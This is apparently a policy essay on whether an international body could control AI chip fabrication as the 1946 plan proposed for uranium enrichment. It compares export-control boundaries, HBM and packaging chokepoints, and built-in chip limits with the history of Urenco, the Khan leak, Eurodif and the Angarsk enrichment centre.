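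The treaty could close this gap by also reserving immersion machines, the more advanced DUV machines, which print through a layer of water. DUV machines print most of the layers even on the newest chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, so making a modern AI chip by any route would then require a reserved plant. But immersion machines are far more common. ASML shipped 131 of them in 2025, Nikon sells them too, and fabs have used them for about two decades to make chips for cars, cameras and household electronics. China bought 33 percent of the machines ASML sold in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and would have to give up much of its existing chip industry.

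Even this wider boundary would exclude a lot of chipmaking. ASML estimates that its PAS 5500 line of machines, introduced in the early 1990s, produces around two-thirds of the components in a current smartphone.

#### By product

The treaty could reserve AI chips above a set level of performance, whatever the process. American export rules adopted in October 2023 show how this could work. They give each chip a score:

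score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A chip that scores 4,800 or more falls under the controls. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Apple says the part of the A18 that runs AI models performs 35 trillion operations per second, so the chip scores about 280 if those operations use 8-bit numbers. A second test uses the score per square millimetre, so that buyers can't avoid the limit by using many smaller chips.

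This boundary classifies both chips correctly and covers much less harmless production, though it still covers some. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, scores above 5,000. It therefore falls within the boundary, which only just included Nvidia's best data-centre chip of 2020. More consumer products will cross the threshold over time if it stays fixed, but raising it will exempt increasingly powerful AI chips.

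The larger problem is that TSMC can use the same machines to make phone processors and AI chips, with the photomasks determining which it makes. A fab that lawfully made phone processors one month could start making AI chips the next. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had the same objection to letting states run plutonium reactors under inspection.

The difficulty is less severe for chips, because inspectors could examine the output and wouldn't have to guess at the owner's intentions. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that current AI chips are easy to distinguish from phone chips by their large amounts of HBM and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, but concedes that designs will change. However, the memory is joined to the processor only during packaging, and phone processors also contain matrix circuits, so inspectors at the fab would have to study the design and see every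 wafer. A boundary based on the product therefore suits licensing better than international ownership, unless the international body also owned every fab that could make the product.

#### By companion step

The remaining option is to control another component that AI chips need, instead of the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would separate the two test chips correctly, since the A100 uses it and the A18 does not. The controls would cover SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, and almost all the HBM they sell is used for AI.

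Production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to separate from production of consumer memory. The dies in an HBM stack are a form of ordinary computer memory, which the same companies make in large volumes for phones and laptops. The international body could take over only the stacking and leave the memory fabs in private hands, or it could take over the fabs and, with them, much of the consumer memory market.

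HBM also depends less on ASML. Micron made an earlier generation, HBM3E, without ASML's EUV machines. CEIAS estimates that CXMT, China's leading memory company, is three to four years behind the world's best, about the same as the gap in processors.

Buyers can also store HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, as new American restrictions came in. That would be enough for about 1.4 million AI chips with five working stacks each, the number in Nvidia's standard H100. Some AI chips need neither HBM nor EUV. Groq, an American company, made its first chips on a 14-nanometre process and kept the model's data in memory on the processor itself. It designed them to run models rather than train them, and running one large model took hundreds of chips.

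Advanced packaging gives similar results on the two test chips if the treaty covers only packaging that joins a processor to HBM, but it is a weaker choke point. TSMC expanded its lines quickly, which suggests that the equipment is not hard to get, and CEIAS names lithography and memory, rather than packaging, as China's main bottlenecks.

| Boundary | Inside today | Harmless production covered | A100 (AI chip, DUV only) | A18 (phone chip, EUV) |
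|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic at the 5-nanometre generation or newer | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Most new phone and laptop processors, many server and networking chips | Left out | Covered |
| Any fab using EUV | The same three, SK hynix, Micron | The same, plus much ordinary memory | Left out | Covered |
| AI chips above a performance level | Production for AI chip designers, mainly at TSMC and SMIC | Some gaming cards | Covered | Left out |
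| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Little, if the body takes only the stacking | Covered | Left out |
| Packaging that joins processors to HBM | Mainly TSMC | Little | Covered | Left out |

The most practical of these boundaries for an international owner is a narrower version of the tool rule, covering every fab that makes logic chips with EUV. Inspectors could recognise such a plant by its machines, only three companies make logic chips this way in volume, and the rule would not cover memory chips. The owner would also become the main supplier of processors to the phone and computer industries, which would have to trust it to protect their designs and deliver their chips.

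A separate control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could restrict most AI chips made with DUV lithography. CNAS suggests allowing HBM exports only to approved chip designers, which is feasible because only a handful of companies need to buy HBM on its own. Companies could still get around both controls by using stockpiled memory, buying from new producers such as CXMT, or making chips that don't need HBM, as Groq does.

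## Does making chips correspond to enriching uranium?

Many writers on AI governance compare AI chips to uranium, but they disagree about which step in developing AI corresponds to enrichment. Enrichment is one of the steps that nuclear agreements control most tightly, so the comparison suggests international control of data centres if the equivalent step is training a model, and of fabs if it is making chips.

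### Three versions of the comparison

Sastry and colleagues compare uranium enrichment to training an AI model. In their analogy, a fab makes chips from raw materials, much as a mine and a mill turn ore into yellowcake, a concentrated uranium powder. Developers then use the chips to train a model, which may fall above or below some level of capability, just as an enrichment plant can produce uranium for bombs or for reactors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reprints their diagram and argues that governments could monitor and control a training run much as they do centrifuge enrichment.

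In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues concede that the analogy between chips and uranium is inexact. Uranium goes into an enrichment plant and comes out changed, but a chip stays in its rack and processes data. They suggest that a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. A fab would then be like a factory that makes centrifuges, though they don't say so themselves.

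*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likens chipmaking to uranium enrichment and calls on governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It also compares the amount of compute behind a model to the amount of fissile material in a bomb. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) draws a similar parallel between advanced lithography and enrichment technology, but calls it imperfect.

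| Source | What corresponds to enrichment | What a chip is like | What a fab is like | What an international body would reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues, main text; Belfield | Training a model | Uranium before enrichment | A mine and mill | Large training runs |
| Sastry and colleagues, footnote | Processing data in a data centre | A centrifuge | A centrifuge factory | Large data centres, with fabs as a backstop |
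| Hendrycks and colleagues | Making chips | Enriched uranium | An enrichment plant | Fabs |

None of these writers proposes international ownership of fabs, so the last column is an inference from each comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track chips and keep them from terrorists and small hostile states, but they also urge the United States to build more fabs of its own. Their position is closer to today's nuclear order, in which several states run enrichment plants, than to the order proposed in 1946.

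Physically, chips are most like centrifuges, because both can be reused. Belfield puts the compute used to train GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations. At a third of their rated speed, 25,000 A100 chips would take about 90 days to do that much work, and could then start on another model. A centrifuge can also go on to the next batch, whereas a bomb destroys the enriched uranium inside it. On this comparison, applying the 1946 plan to AI would mean putting data centres under international control before fabs. Fabs might still be the better place for control, because advanced chips are much harder to make than centrifuges.

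### Fabrication and the 1946 conditions

The reasoning of the 1946 consultants implies that a stage is worth reserving for international control if the danger cannot arise without it and it is scarce, visible, separable from ordinary industry and slow to copy.

Neither enrichment nor leading-edge fabrication is strictly necessary. A state can make a bomb from plutonium, and a developer can train a model on a larger number of older chips. In an April 2026 debate with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited estimates that China, limited to 7-nanometre production, had about a tenth as much compute as the United States. Huang replied that China had enough spare electricity to link together four or ten times as many chips. Nvidia wants to sell to China, so Huang had a commercial reason to play down the effect of export controls, and his only figure for Huawei's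 output was "millions" of chips.

But Patel accepted that China could eventually train a model like Mythos, which Anthropic had just withheld from public release because of its hacking ability. He thought that a shortage of compute would delay this and limit how many copies China could run. International control of fabrication would likewise delay such models and limit their numbers, whereas a state without enriched uranium or plutonium cannot build a nuclear bomb at all.

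Fabrication compares better on the scarcity of suppliers. Sastry and colleagues point out that each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one. This comparison slightly overstates chipmaking's advantage, because the Group's list covers parts and materials rather than whole plants. Four companies do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment, so enrichment plants are about as concentrated as leading-edge logic fabs. The EUV machine has no nuclear equivalent, though, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) calls it a "particularly clear chokepoint". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 fabs. *The Closing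 Window* (2026) urges governments to preserve this concentration by letting chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to accept future inspections.

A secret fab would also be harder to build than a secret enrichment plant. Iran put centrifuges inside a mountain at Fordow. Koopmanschap and Barten judge in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to change if dangerous models come to need much less compute.

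Chips are harder to trace than uranium because they emit no radiation. Border guards can screen cargo for nuclear material, although shielding can hide uranium from their detectors. Inspectors can also wipe a surface in an enrichment plant and learn from the particles how highly the plant has enriched uranium, but a similar sample from a data centre would not show what its chips had computed.

Chipmaking also takes longer to copy than uranium enrichment. Pakistan and North Korea both built centrifuge plants, but even Nikon and Canon failed to match ASML's EUV machines.

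Chip fabrication fits the enrichment model least well on separability, because fabs that make AI chips also make many other chips, while commercial enrichment plants mostly serve one industry, nuclear power. Belfield cites a 2024 estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of all chips made with processes finer than 7 nanometres. Their share of the wafers is larger, about 12 percent, because AI processors are so big. Belfield sees the small number as an advantage, since controls on AI chips would leave nearly all other chips alone. This advantage applies to rules about products, but an international body that owned the fabs would also make the other 99 percent of chips.

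### Why uranium has a grade and chips don't

A treaty can allow reactor fuel and forbid bomb material because inspectors can tell them apart by measuring the share of uranium-235. Engineers can also measure the effort of separating isotopes to get from one to the other, which they count in separative work units.

An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product, which contains more uranium-235, and leftovers called tails, which contain less. If F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails, and x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each, then

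F = P × (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T), and T = F − P

work = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)). V is zero for an even mixture and rises as the material gets closer to being purely one form or the other.

To make 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium (0.711 percent), with tails of 0.3 percent, a plant needs about 218 kilograms of feed and leaves about 217 kilograms of tails. V is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, so the separative work is about 193 units.

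Suppose the plant first enriches to 5 percent, the upper end of ordinary reactor fuel. It needs about 20.8 kilograms of this material to make the final kilogram, and each takes 7.2 units of work, for a total of 150. The second step takes only 43 more, so the plant has done about 78 percent of the work by the time it reaches 5 percent. This assumes that the second step leaves tails at the natural level, which the plant reuses as feed. If the second step strips its tails down to 0.3 percent instead, the plant needs less of the 5 percent material and the share falls to 71 percent.

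| Enriched to | Share of the work for 90 percent, if the second step's tails return as natural feed | Share if it strips its tails to 0.3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 74 percent | 66 percent |
| 5 percent | 78 percent | 71 percent |
| 20 percent | 92 percent | 90 percent |

Other states can use these figures to estimate their warning time. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year could turn natural uranium into about 26 kilograms of 90 percent material in a year, roughly enough for one bomb. If it started with 540 kilograms of 5 percent material, it would need less than three months, plus the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges.

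Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use", and that AI has nothing similar. They are right about AI, but they overstate the nuclear case. Reactor fuel is clearly distinct from weapons-grade uranium, but the line between civilian and military enrichment plants is much less clear, because the same centrifuges can produce both materials. Still, a state has to enrich reactor fuel further before using it in a bomb, which gives inspectors a chance to notice.

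A finished AI chip has no grade equivalent to uranium's enrichment level. Sastry and colleagues suggest operations per watt as a comparable measure of a chip's quality. But a more efficient chip is better for every use, and a weather service wants efficiency as much as an AI developer does, so the measure doesn't distinguish between their uses. The score in the American export rules has the same limitation.

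The closest equivalent to an enrichment grade appears later, when someone trains a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. GPT-4 passed that threshold with 25,000 chips in about 90 days, or 2.25 million chip-days. A weather service with 1,000 of the same chips would use as many chip-days in a little over six years without producing a dangerous model. The two uses differ in how many operations go into a single model, and nobody can know that when the chips leave the fab.

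Even in the data centre, it can be hard to tell what chips are being used for. Ansari notes that power consumption alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Software that also looks at network traffic and processor activity has identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but only when the operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

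### Could limits built into chips serve as a grade?

A designer could deliberately make a weaker grade of chip. Belfield suggests states could sell chips with restricted networking to countries they wouldn't trust with ordinary ones. Such a chip would work normally alone or in a small group, but would exchange data with other chips too slowly for a large training run. Like reactor fuel, it would be useful as sold but would need further work before anyone could put it to dangerous use.

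This grade of chip doesn't exist yet. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, and places networking limits built into the chip in the least mature category, "speculative". One proposal would limit chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second when communicating outside an approved group. But nobody has published a calculation of what limit would stop frontier training and still allow legitimate scientific computing. Large weather simulations also need many connected chips, so the limit would separate jobs by size, whatever their purpose. Developers are also learning to train models over slow connections. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion adjustable parameters across several continents over ordinary internet links, though frontier models are far larger.

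Another approach is to meter the chip, so that it starts with a set allowance of computation and needs a digitally signed licence to get more. In one design that Ansari reviews, up to 10,000 small security circuits would each control part of the chip. Each circuit would have just under 40,000 transistors, and together they would use about half a percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. In another design, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance.

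Licences would work much like the fuel leases that the 1946 consultants wanted, because the international body would keep some control over the chip after delivery. But the body could not tell from a licence what the chip was doing. A meter only counts operations, so the body would also need to know which chips were working together and on what.

Ansari says both meters and off-switches need research and development. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had them. By that estimate, a treaty signed today couldn't rely on them for at least five years. *The Closing Window* similarly says that mechanisms for telling training from the ordinary running of models would have to move beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

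Removing a chip's built-in limit also differs from enriching uranium. Enriching uranium from 5 to 90 percent takes about 43 units of enrichment work for every kilogram produced, and the last kilogram takes as much work as the first. An attacker might remove a chip's limit with a stolen signing key or a software flaw, and could then use the same method on every chip of that design. In 1946 the public trusted denatured fuel too much, and governments could make the same mistake with chips that have built-in limits.

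Ansari answers that the mechanism only has to make tampering evident, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This standard is easier to meet, but it only helps if inspectors can return to examine the chips.

Built-in limits give an international body a reason to be at the fab. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes a check that new chips carry the required mechanisms. A body that ran the fab would be well placed to make this check, since it would handle the masks and print the circuits itself. But inspectors might be able to do the same by approving designs and cutting open samples, so the check is a stronger argument for access to the fab than for owning it.

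### After the chip leaves the fab

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a hidden stock of bomb material stays dangerous indefinitely. Chips keep working for years but go out of date. Belfield argues that this makes them hard to stockpile, because a company that stops buying new chips will soon be unable to compete at the frontier. The B200 came out four years after the A100 and is roughly seven times as fast, which supports this argument.

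As chips age, some dangers shrink but others don't. A stock of old chips becomes less worrying each year if the fear is that one state will get far ahead of the others. But if the fear is a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, chips that can train it today will still be able to train it in five years, even if better chips are on sale by then. A new owner of the fabs also wouldn't control chips already sold.

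Because chips last, a fab's output builds up year after year. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips. It particularly highlights the risk that a country could join the agreement, build up its own chip industry as a member and then withdraw. This is a good argument for paying attention to fabs, whether or not chips resemble uranium.

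Trained models are a bigger problem for the comparison because, unlike uranium, they can be copied. Sastry and colleagues point out that knowing how to design a bomb is often not enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material. But someone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can skip the costly training and run the model on far fewer chips than training requires. No control on fabrication could recall a model once its weights were public.

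### Does the comparison have to be exact?

Critics think these differences make nuclear control a poor guide for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear regime works as an export cartel, which needs something outsiders can't get elsewhere. Enriched uranium and plutonium qualify, but chips do only for now, because China can learn to make them and better algorithms can reduce the need for them. Nuclear weapons also give a state a sudden advantage, since even one crude bomb changes how others treat it. AI becomes useful gradually, so a state shut out of the best chips would still get much of the benefit from slightly worse ones.

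AI also has many more ordinary uses than enriched uranium. When Patel compared compute to enriched uranium, Huang called it "a lousy analogy" and said the same logic would apply to microprocessors, memory and even electricity. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay on an American proposal for an AI Manhattan Project, suggests that advanced AI may be more like electricity or computers, which every modern army needs but nobody treats as weapons. The essay also doubts that developers will need enormous data centres. That doubt looks less plausible now that AI companies have bought nearly all the available high-bandwidth memory.

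These arguments suggest that international control of fabs would burden much of the world economy without denying anyone AI altogether. This objection is serious, and more so because chips have no equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. The claim about scarce inputs is weaker. AI Frontiers describes enriched uranium and plutonium as specialised minerals, but industrial plants produce both, and natural uranium is fairly widespread. Bomb material is scarce because few states have learned to make it and treaties restrict those that might, so chips differ from it only in degree.

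AI Frontiers also points to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. The smuggling shows how hard it is to control chips after sale, but those chips still came from fabs that someone could have monitored. Klyman and Piliero reject most of the comparison but accept that compute can be controlled, because few countries make powerful enough chips. They are much more pessimistic about stopping the spread of trained models.

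Defenders of the comparison say it doesn't have to be exact. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many of them use the comparison to describe strategic problems, learn from failures or make ambitious proposals thinkable, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. Sastry and colleagues similarly call their analogy imperfect but encouraging, because governments have managed the risks of enrichment for decades.

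This reply justifies using nuclear history to decide where to consider control. Fabs depend on rare machines and are hard to hide, so they are a sensible candidate even if chips are nothing like uranium. But the claim that an institution designed for enrichment would also work for chips depends on a closer similarity, and the most important difference here is that chips have no equivalent of low-enriched fuel. An enrichment company can sell 5 percent fuel to every customer that accepts inspection while refusing to sell 90 percent material to anyone. Until limits built into chips work, an international owner of fabs could sell only full-strength chips, and would have to decide which states and companies could buy them and how many each could have.

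## What multinational ownership of enrichment plants achieved

In 1946 the United States proposed that a single international body own all enrichment plants, but the proposal was never adopted. From the early 1970s, several groups of states jointly owned enrichment plants, though none had a monopoly on enrichment. Their experience is the best available evidence on joint ownership of a dangerous technology.

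In 2004 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked a group of experts whether more of the nuclear industry should work this way. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), applied two tests. The non-proliferation test is how likely a plant is to help someone get a bomb. A thief or an operator could remove uranium, the technology could leak, a state could use the plant as cover for a secret one, or the host could expel its partners and take over (a "breakout"). The supply test is whether a state without its own plant can count on getting fuel.

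The group noted that arrangements seldom satisfy both tests fully. One reason is that a partner with more control over a plant can be surer of its fuel but also learns more about enriching uranium.

### Urenco

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 and founded Urenco under it. Their main motive was commercial, according to the IAEA group. All three were developing centrifuges, and none could enrich uranium at a competitive price if it supplied only its own reactors. An enrichment plant in West Germany was also politically sensitive, so the partners put the first German-owned capacity in the Netherlands, in a joint plant with an international staff.

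The treaty, published as the UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), separates commercial operation from political control. Companies in which the three countries had a right to equal shares would build and run the plants. A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, supervises the companies and can give them binding orders. Its decisions must be unanimous, so each government can veto the export of centrifuges, the transfer of the technology to another country or the site of a new plant.

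No partner may exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, and can go ahead alone only if they don't accept within four months. The joint companies may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. But the ban on rival work covers only commercial projects, so its wording left Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, free to enrich uranium for its armed forces elsewhere. After the first ten years a partner can leave with a year's notice, but its promises about weapons, inspection and secrecy stay in force until the partners agree on replacements.

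The partnership soon came under strain over technology and money. The three countries had planned to settle on one centrifuge design, but each had already spent heavily on its own and refused to abandon it, so in 1974 they agreed to keep developing separate designs. They had also planned to invest equally in every plant, but by the mid-1970s the host country was paying two-thirds, and its share later rose to 90 percent. Until 1993 Urenco was in practice three national companies, each able to design, make and run its own centrifuges, so a partner that left before then would have kept a complete enrichment industry.

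More than twenty years after the treaty, Urenco reorganised as a single business, with plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany. This corporate restructuring gave Urenco its best protection against a breakout. The IAEA group judged that a country leaving afterwards could keep its existing plant running but would struggle to make centrifuges for a new one.

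The treaty also separates government control from share ownership. In May 2013 the Dutch government agreed in principle to sell its third of the company, and Dutch officials expected a better price if all the owners sold together, giving the buyer control. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) explained that any sale would have had to comply with the treaty, so a private buyer would still have answered to the Joint Committee. The sale never happened. Urenco's *Annual Report 2022* lists the energy companies E.ON and RWE as equal owners of the German holding company.

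### How Khan got the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for FDO, a Dutch contractor to Urenco. A British government file, summarised in *The Khan Affair* (2021), suggests that his employers gave him much of the design information he is usually said to have stolen from Urenco. His clearance didn't cover secret Urenco papers, but because of a misunderstanding his employers asked him to work on them. He spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge that Urenco planned to produce at Almelo. He took documents home, where his wife helped to translate them, and staff saw him in the production area with a writing pad. He also asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings.

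The partners' Joint Committee had to approve any citizen of a country outside the partnership who worked on the project. A Dutch security officer never told the committee about Khan, so the British and German governments had no chance to veto him. The Dutch authorities later forced the officer to retire. Officials had also assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge papers, although the checks weren't designed to identify people who might help another country build a bomb. The file gives only the British view, and British officials had a strong interest in blaming the Dutch.

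Khan lost his access to centrifuge work in 1975, after colleagues became suspicious, and returned to Pakistan. Tam Dalyell, a British MP, complained in Parliament that the Dutch had waited four years to tell their partners (Hansard (1979)). He argued that an earlier warning might have led British officials to ask why Pakistan wanted high-frequency inverters, which power centrifuges. When the Joint Committee reviewed security in 1979, it found the rules adequate in principle and tightened compliance checks. The Dutch government gave Britain its internal report on the affair in confidence, and Margaret Thatcher told MPs that she couldn't discuss the findings (Hansard (1980)).

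Pakistan enriched uranium for its bombs with centrifuges based on Urenco's designs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to other countries. Libya's first machines resembled Urenco's first model, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. Libya then ordered parts for 10,000 better machines based on a second-generation Urenco centrifuge. Iran declared about 920 of the simpler machines to the IAEA.

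Joint ownership was partly to blame for the leak. The German designs were in the Netherlands because the partners were sharing them, so a lapse in one country exposed the work of two. But a careless contractor could just as easily have leaked a purely Dutch programme's secrets.

### From diffusion to centrifuges

The leak did so much damage because a centrifuge plant can be small. The older method, gaseous diffusion, needs an enormous one. A diffusion plant pumps uranium hexafluoride gas against a porous membrane. Molecules that contain uranium-235 weigh 349 atomic mass units and those with uranium-238 weigh 352, so the lighter ones move slightly faster and pass through a little more often. A single stage can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most

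α = √(352 / 349) ≈ 1.0043

and the minimum number of stages needed to raise the ratio from R₁ to R₂ is

n = ln(R₂ / R₁) / ln(α)

Enriching natural uranium to 4 percent uranium-235 multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 5.8. Diffusion takes at least 410 stages to do this, and real plants need over a thousand. Centrifuges that multiply the ratio by a modest 1.2 per stage need about 10 stages. Reaching 90 percent takes about 40 stages with the same centrifuges and at least 1,670 with diffusion. Each centrifuge handles very little gas, so a stage in a commercial plant consists of many machines working in parallel.

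Pumping gas through the membranes also takes a lot of electricity. The IAEA group estimated that a diffusion plant would need about 3,000 megawatts, the output of three large reactors, to do 10 million units of separative work a year. That is roughly 2,600 kilowatt-hours per unit, compared with about 50 for a modern centrifuge. Russia has converted all four of its diffusion complexes to centrifuges (Bukharin 2004), and the other commercial producers have also given up diffusion.

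The same savings make a plant easier to hide. With modern centrifuges, a plant of 5,000 units a year, enough for about one bomb, would draw less than 30 kilowatts, about as much as two dozen American homes. The IAEA group thought these machines would fit in a large office conference room. The early types that Pakistan copied each do only one or two units of work a year, so a plant of the same capacity would need thousands of them, but even those would fit in an ordinary industrial building.

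The 1946 consultants had relied on a secret programme being too large to hide. Centrifuges weakened that safeguard by making smaller plants possible, and joint ownership of the big commercial plants did not restore it.

### Eurodif and the "black box"

France organised the other large European partnership, Eurodif, in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran. Its single diffusion plant was in France. Each partner received a share of the enriched uranium in proportion to its investment, but only France knew how to make the plant's membranes. Eurodif had no committee of governments like Urenco's, and French law alone governed the plant, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

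This arrangement is called a "black box". The partners own part of the plant, receive some of its output or profits and may sit on its board, but they don't learn how the critical equipment works. Even international inspectors see only part of what is inside, because plant owners want to protect trade secrets and inspection agencies would rather their staff didn't learn how to build centrifuges. At centrifuge plants, IAEA inspectors measure the uranium going in and out, and visit the centrifuge halls at short notice to take samples.

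Eurodif did well on non-proliferation. France kept its membrane technology to itself, and none of the other European partners built an enrichment plant of its own. The drawback was that the foreign shareholders couldn't assess technical risks for themselves. When Eurodif needed to replace diffusion with centrifuges, they had to rely on a confidential French assessment. The IAEA group thought that partners with a lot of money at stake might find this unacceptable.

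France then had to look abroad for centrifuges. Areva, the French state-owned company that ran Eurodif, bought half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes centrifuges based on Urenco's designs. Urenco owned the other half, according to a later treaty (UK government). Before the deal could go ahead, France had to accept the Almelo rules through the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005 (UK government). Urenco says that a separate treaty with the United States applied the same conditions to its plant there.

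Eurodif's first serious problem was commercial. Italy had signed up for 23 percent of the output but built fewer reactors than it expected, and it still had to pay for uranium it couldn't use. Italy renegotiated, and the French share grew. The IAEA group concluded that a multinational plant needs a solid economic justification as much as a national one does.

The second strain was the Iranian revolution. In 1974 the Shah's government had lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, which entitled Iran to buy 10 percent of its output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. It held 10 percent of Eurodif indirectly, by owning 40 percent of a Franco-Iranian company called Sofidif, which owned 25 percent of Eurodif. Iran was also due to own 20 percent of Coredif, a consortium formed to study a second plant, according to the Federation of American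 Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

The plant opened in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. The new leaders had little interest in nuclear power at first, and they cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Eurodif and Sofidif sought damages, and *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021) records a 1982 dispute in the French courts over whether the companies could freeze the loan repayments owed to Iran. The two sides settled at the end of 1991, and Iran got back $1.6 billion, including interest. By then Iran wanted the uranium, but France said the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver any.

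Iran kept its shares in the company, but under the 1991 settlement it had no right to enriched uranium and no access to the technology (French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2007). After the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006, Iran also stopped receiving dividends on its one-tenth stake.

Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that foreign suppliers can't be trusted. But Iran broke the agreement first, which weakens their case. It also began its secret centrifuge programme in the mid-1980s, years before France refused to deliver. They are right, though, that a minority share gave Iran no power over a plant on French soil.

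### Angarsk and the fuel banks

Russia offered a newer version of the black box. In November 2005 it proposed a joint venture to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil, and Iran turned it down. Russian officials then turned the idea into a centre open to any state that met its non-proliferation commitments, as Loukianova describes in *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*. Russia and Kazakhstan set up the centre in 2007 at Angarsk in Siberia, and Ukraine and Armenia joined later.

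The International Uranium Enrichment Centre is a joint-stock company that buys enrichment from the Russian complex next door. It owns no enrichment plant and installed no centrifuges. Russia planned to keep 51 percent of the shares and offer the rest to foreign partners in small stakes. When Ukraine bought 10 percent in 2010, Russia's share fell from 90 to 80 percent, according to the WISE Uranium Project. Members get dividends and guaranteed access to enrichment. A Russian statement, which the IAEA circulated as *Establishment, Structure and Operation of the International Uranium Enrichment Centre* (2007), rules out any transfer of the technology. It also provides for an advisory joint committee of the member governments, which gives the foreign members no veto comparable to the one Urenco's governments hold.

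Accounts differ on what members give up in return. Loukianova reports that the centre's charter forbids them to develop their own enrichment. The IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* describes the aim as assured access without "restricting development of national nuclear fuel cycle programmes". The difference mattered little in practice, because none of the three foreign members had an enrichment plant to close.

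Kazakhstan also owned half of a second venture with Russia. In 2009 the venture considered adding capacity at Angarsk, but the partners shelved the plan a year later. Kazakhstan later sold all but one of its shares in the venture, though it stayed in the international centre (International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020)). Ukraine had a much worse problem from 2022, when Russia, which hosted its assured supply, invaded it. Ukraine's nuclear operator stopped buying Russian fuel and turned to the American company Westinghouse.

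Angarsk also holds a reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to load a large reactor about twice. Russia pays for it and the IAEA controls its release. Since February 2011, IAEA members have been able to apply for it if politics prevents them from buying fuel.

The IAEA has a second reserve in Kazakhstan, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant. It was approved in 2015 (Rosatom, *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved*, 2015), opened in 2017, and received its uranium, about 90 tonnes, in 2019. Governments and a private foundation funded it with about $150 million. The IAEA owns this uranium outright, which makes the reserve the closest thing to the international ownership proposed in 1946. But the reserve only stores uranium, which the IAEA has to buy from existing enrichment companies. No state is known to have drawn on either reserve.

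### Why few states gave up enrichment

*Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) attributes the renewed interest in joint ownership largely to fear that more countries would acquire enrichment and reprocessing. The IAEA's expert group listed the arguments for and against five kinds of enrichment arrangement but did not rank the five.

| Arrangement | Owner of the plants | Main advantage | Main drawback |
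|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers guarantee each other's customers | Existing companies | Spreads no know-how | Customers may doubt a private company's promise |
| A group of governments guarantees supply | Existing companies | A stronger promise | Supplier states can still withhold consent |
| The IAEA guarantees supply, perhaps with a fuel bank | Existing companies | Broad international backing | Needs approval from a board of 35 governments |
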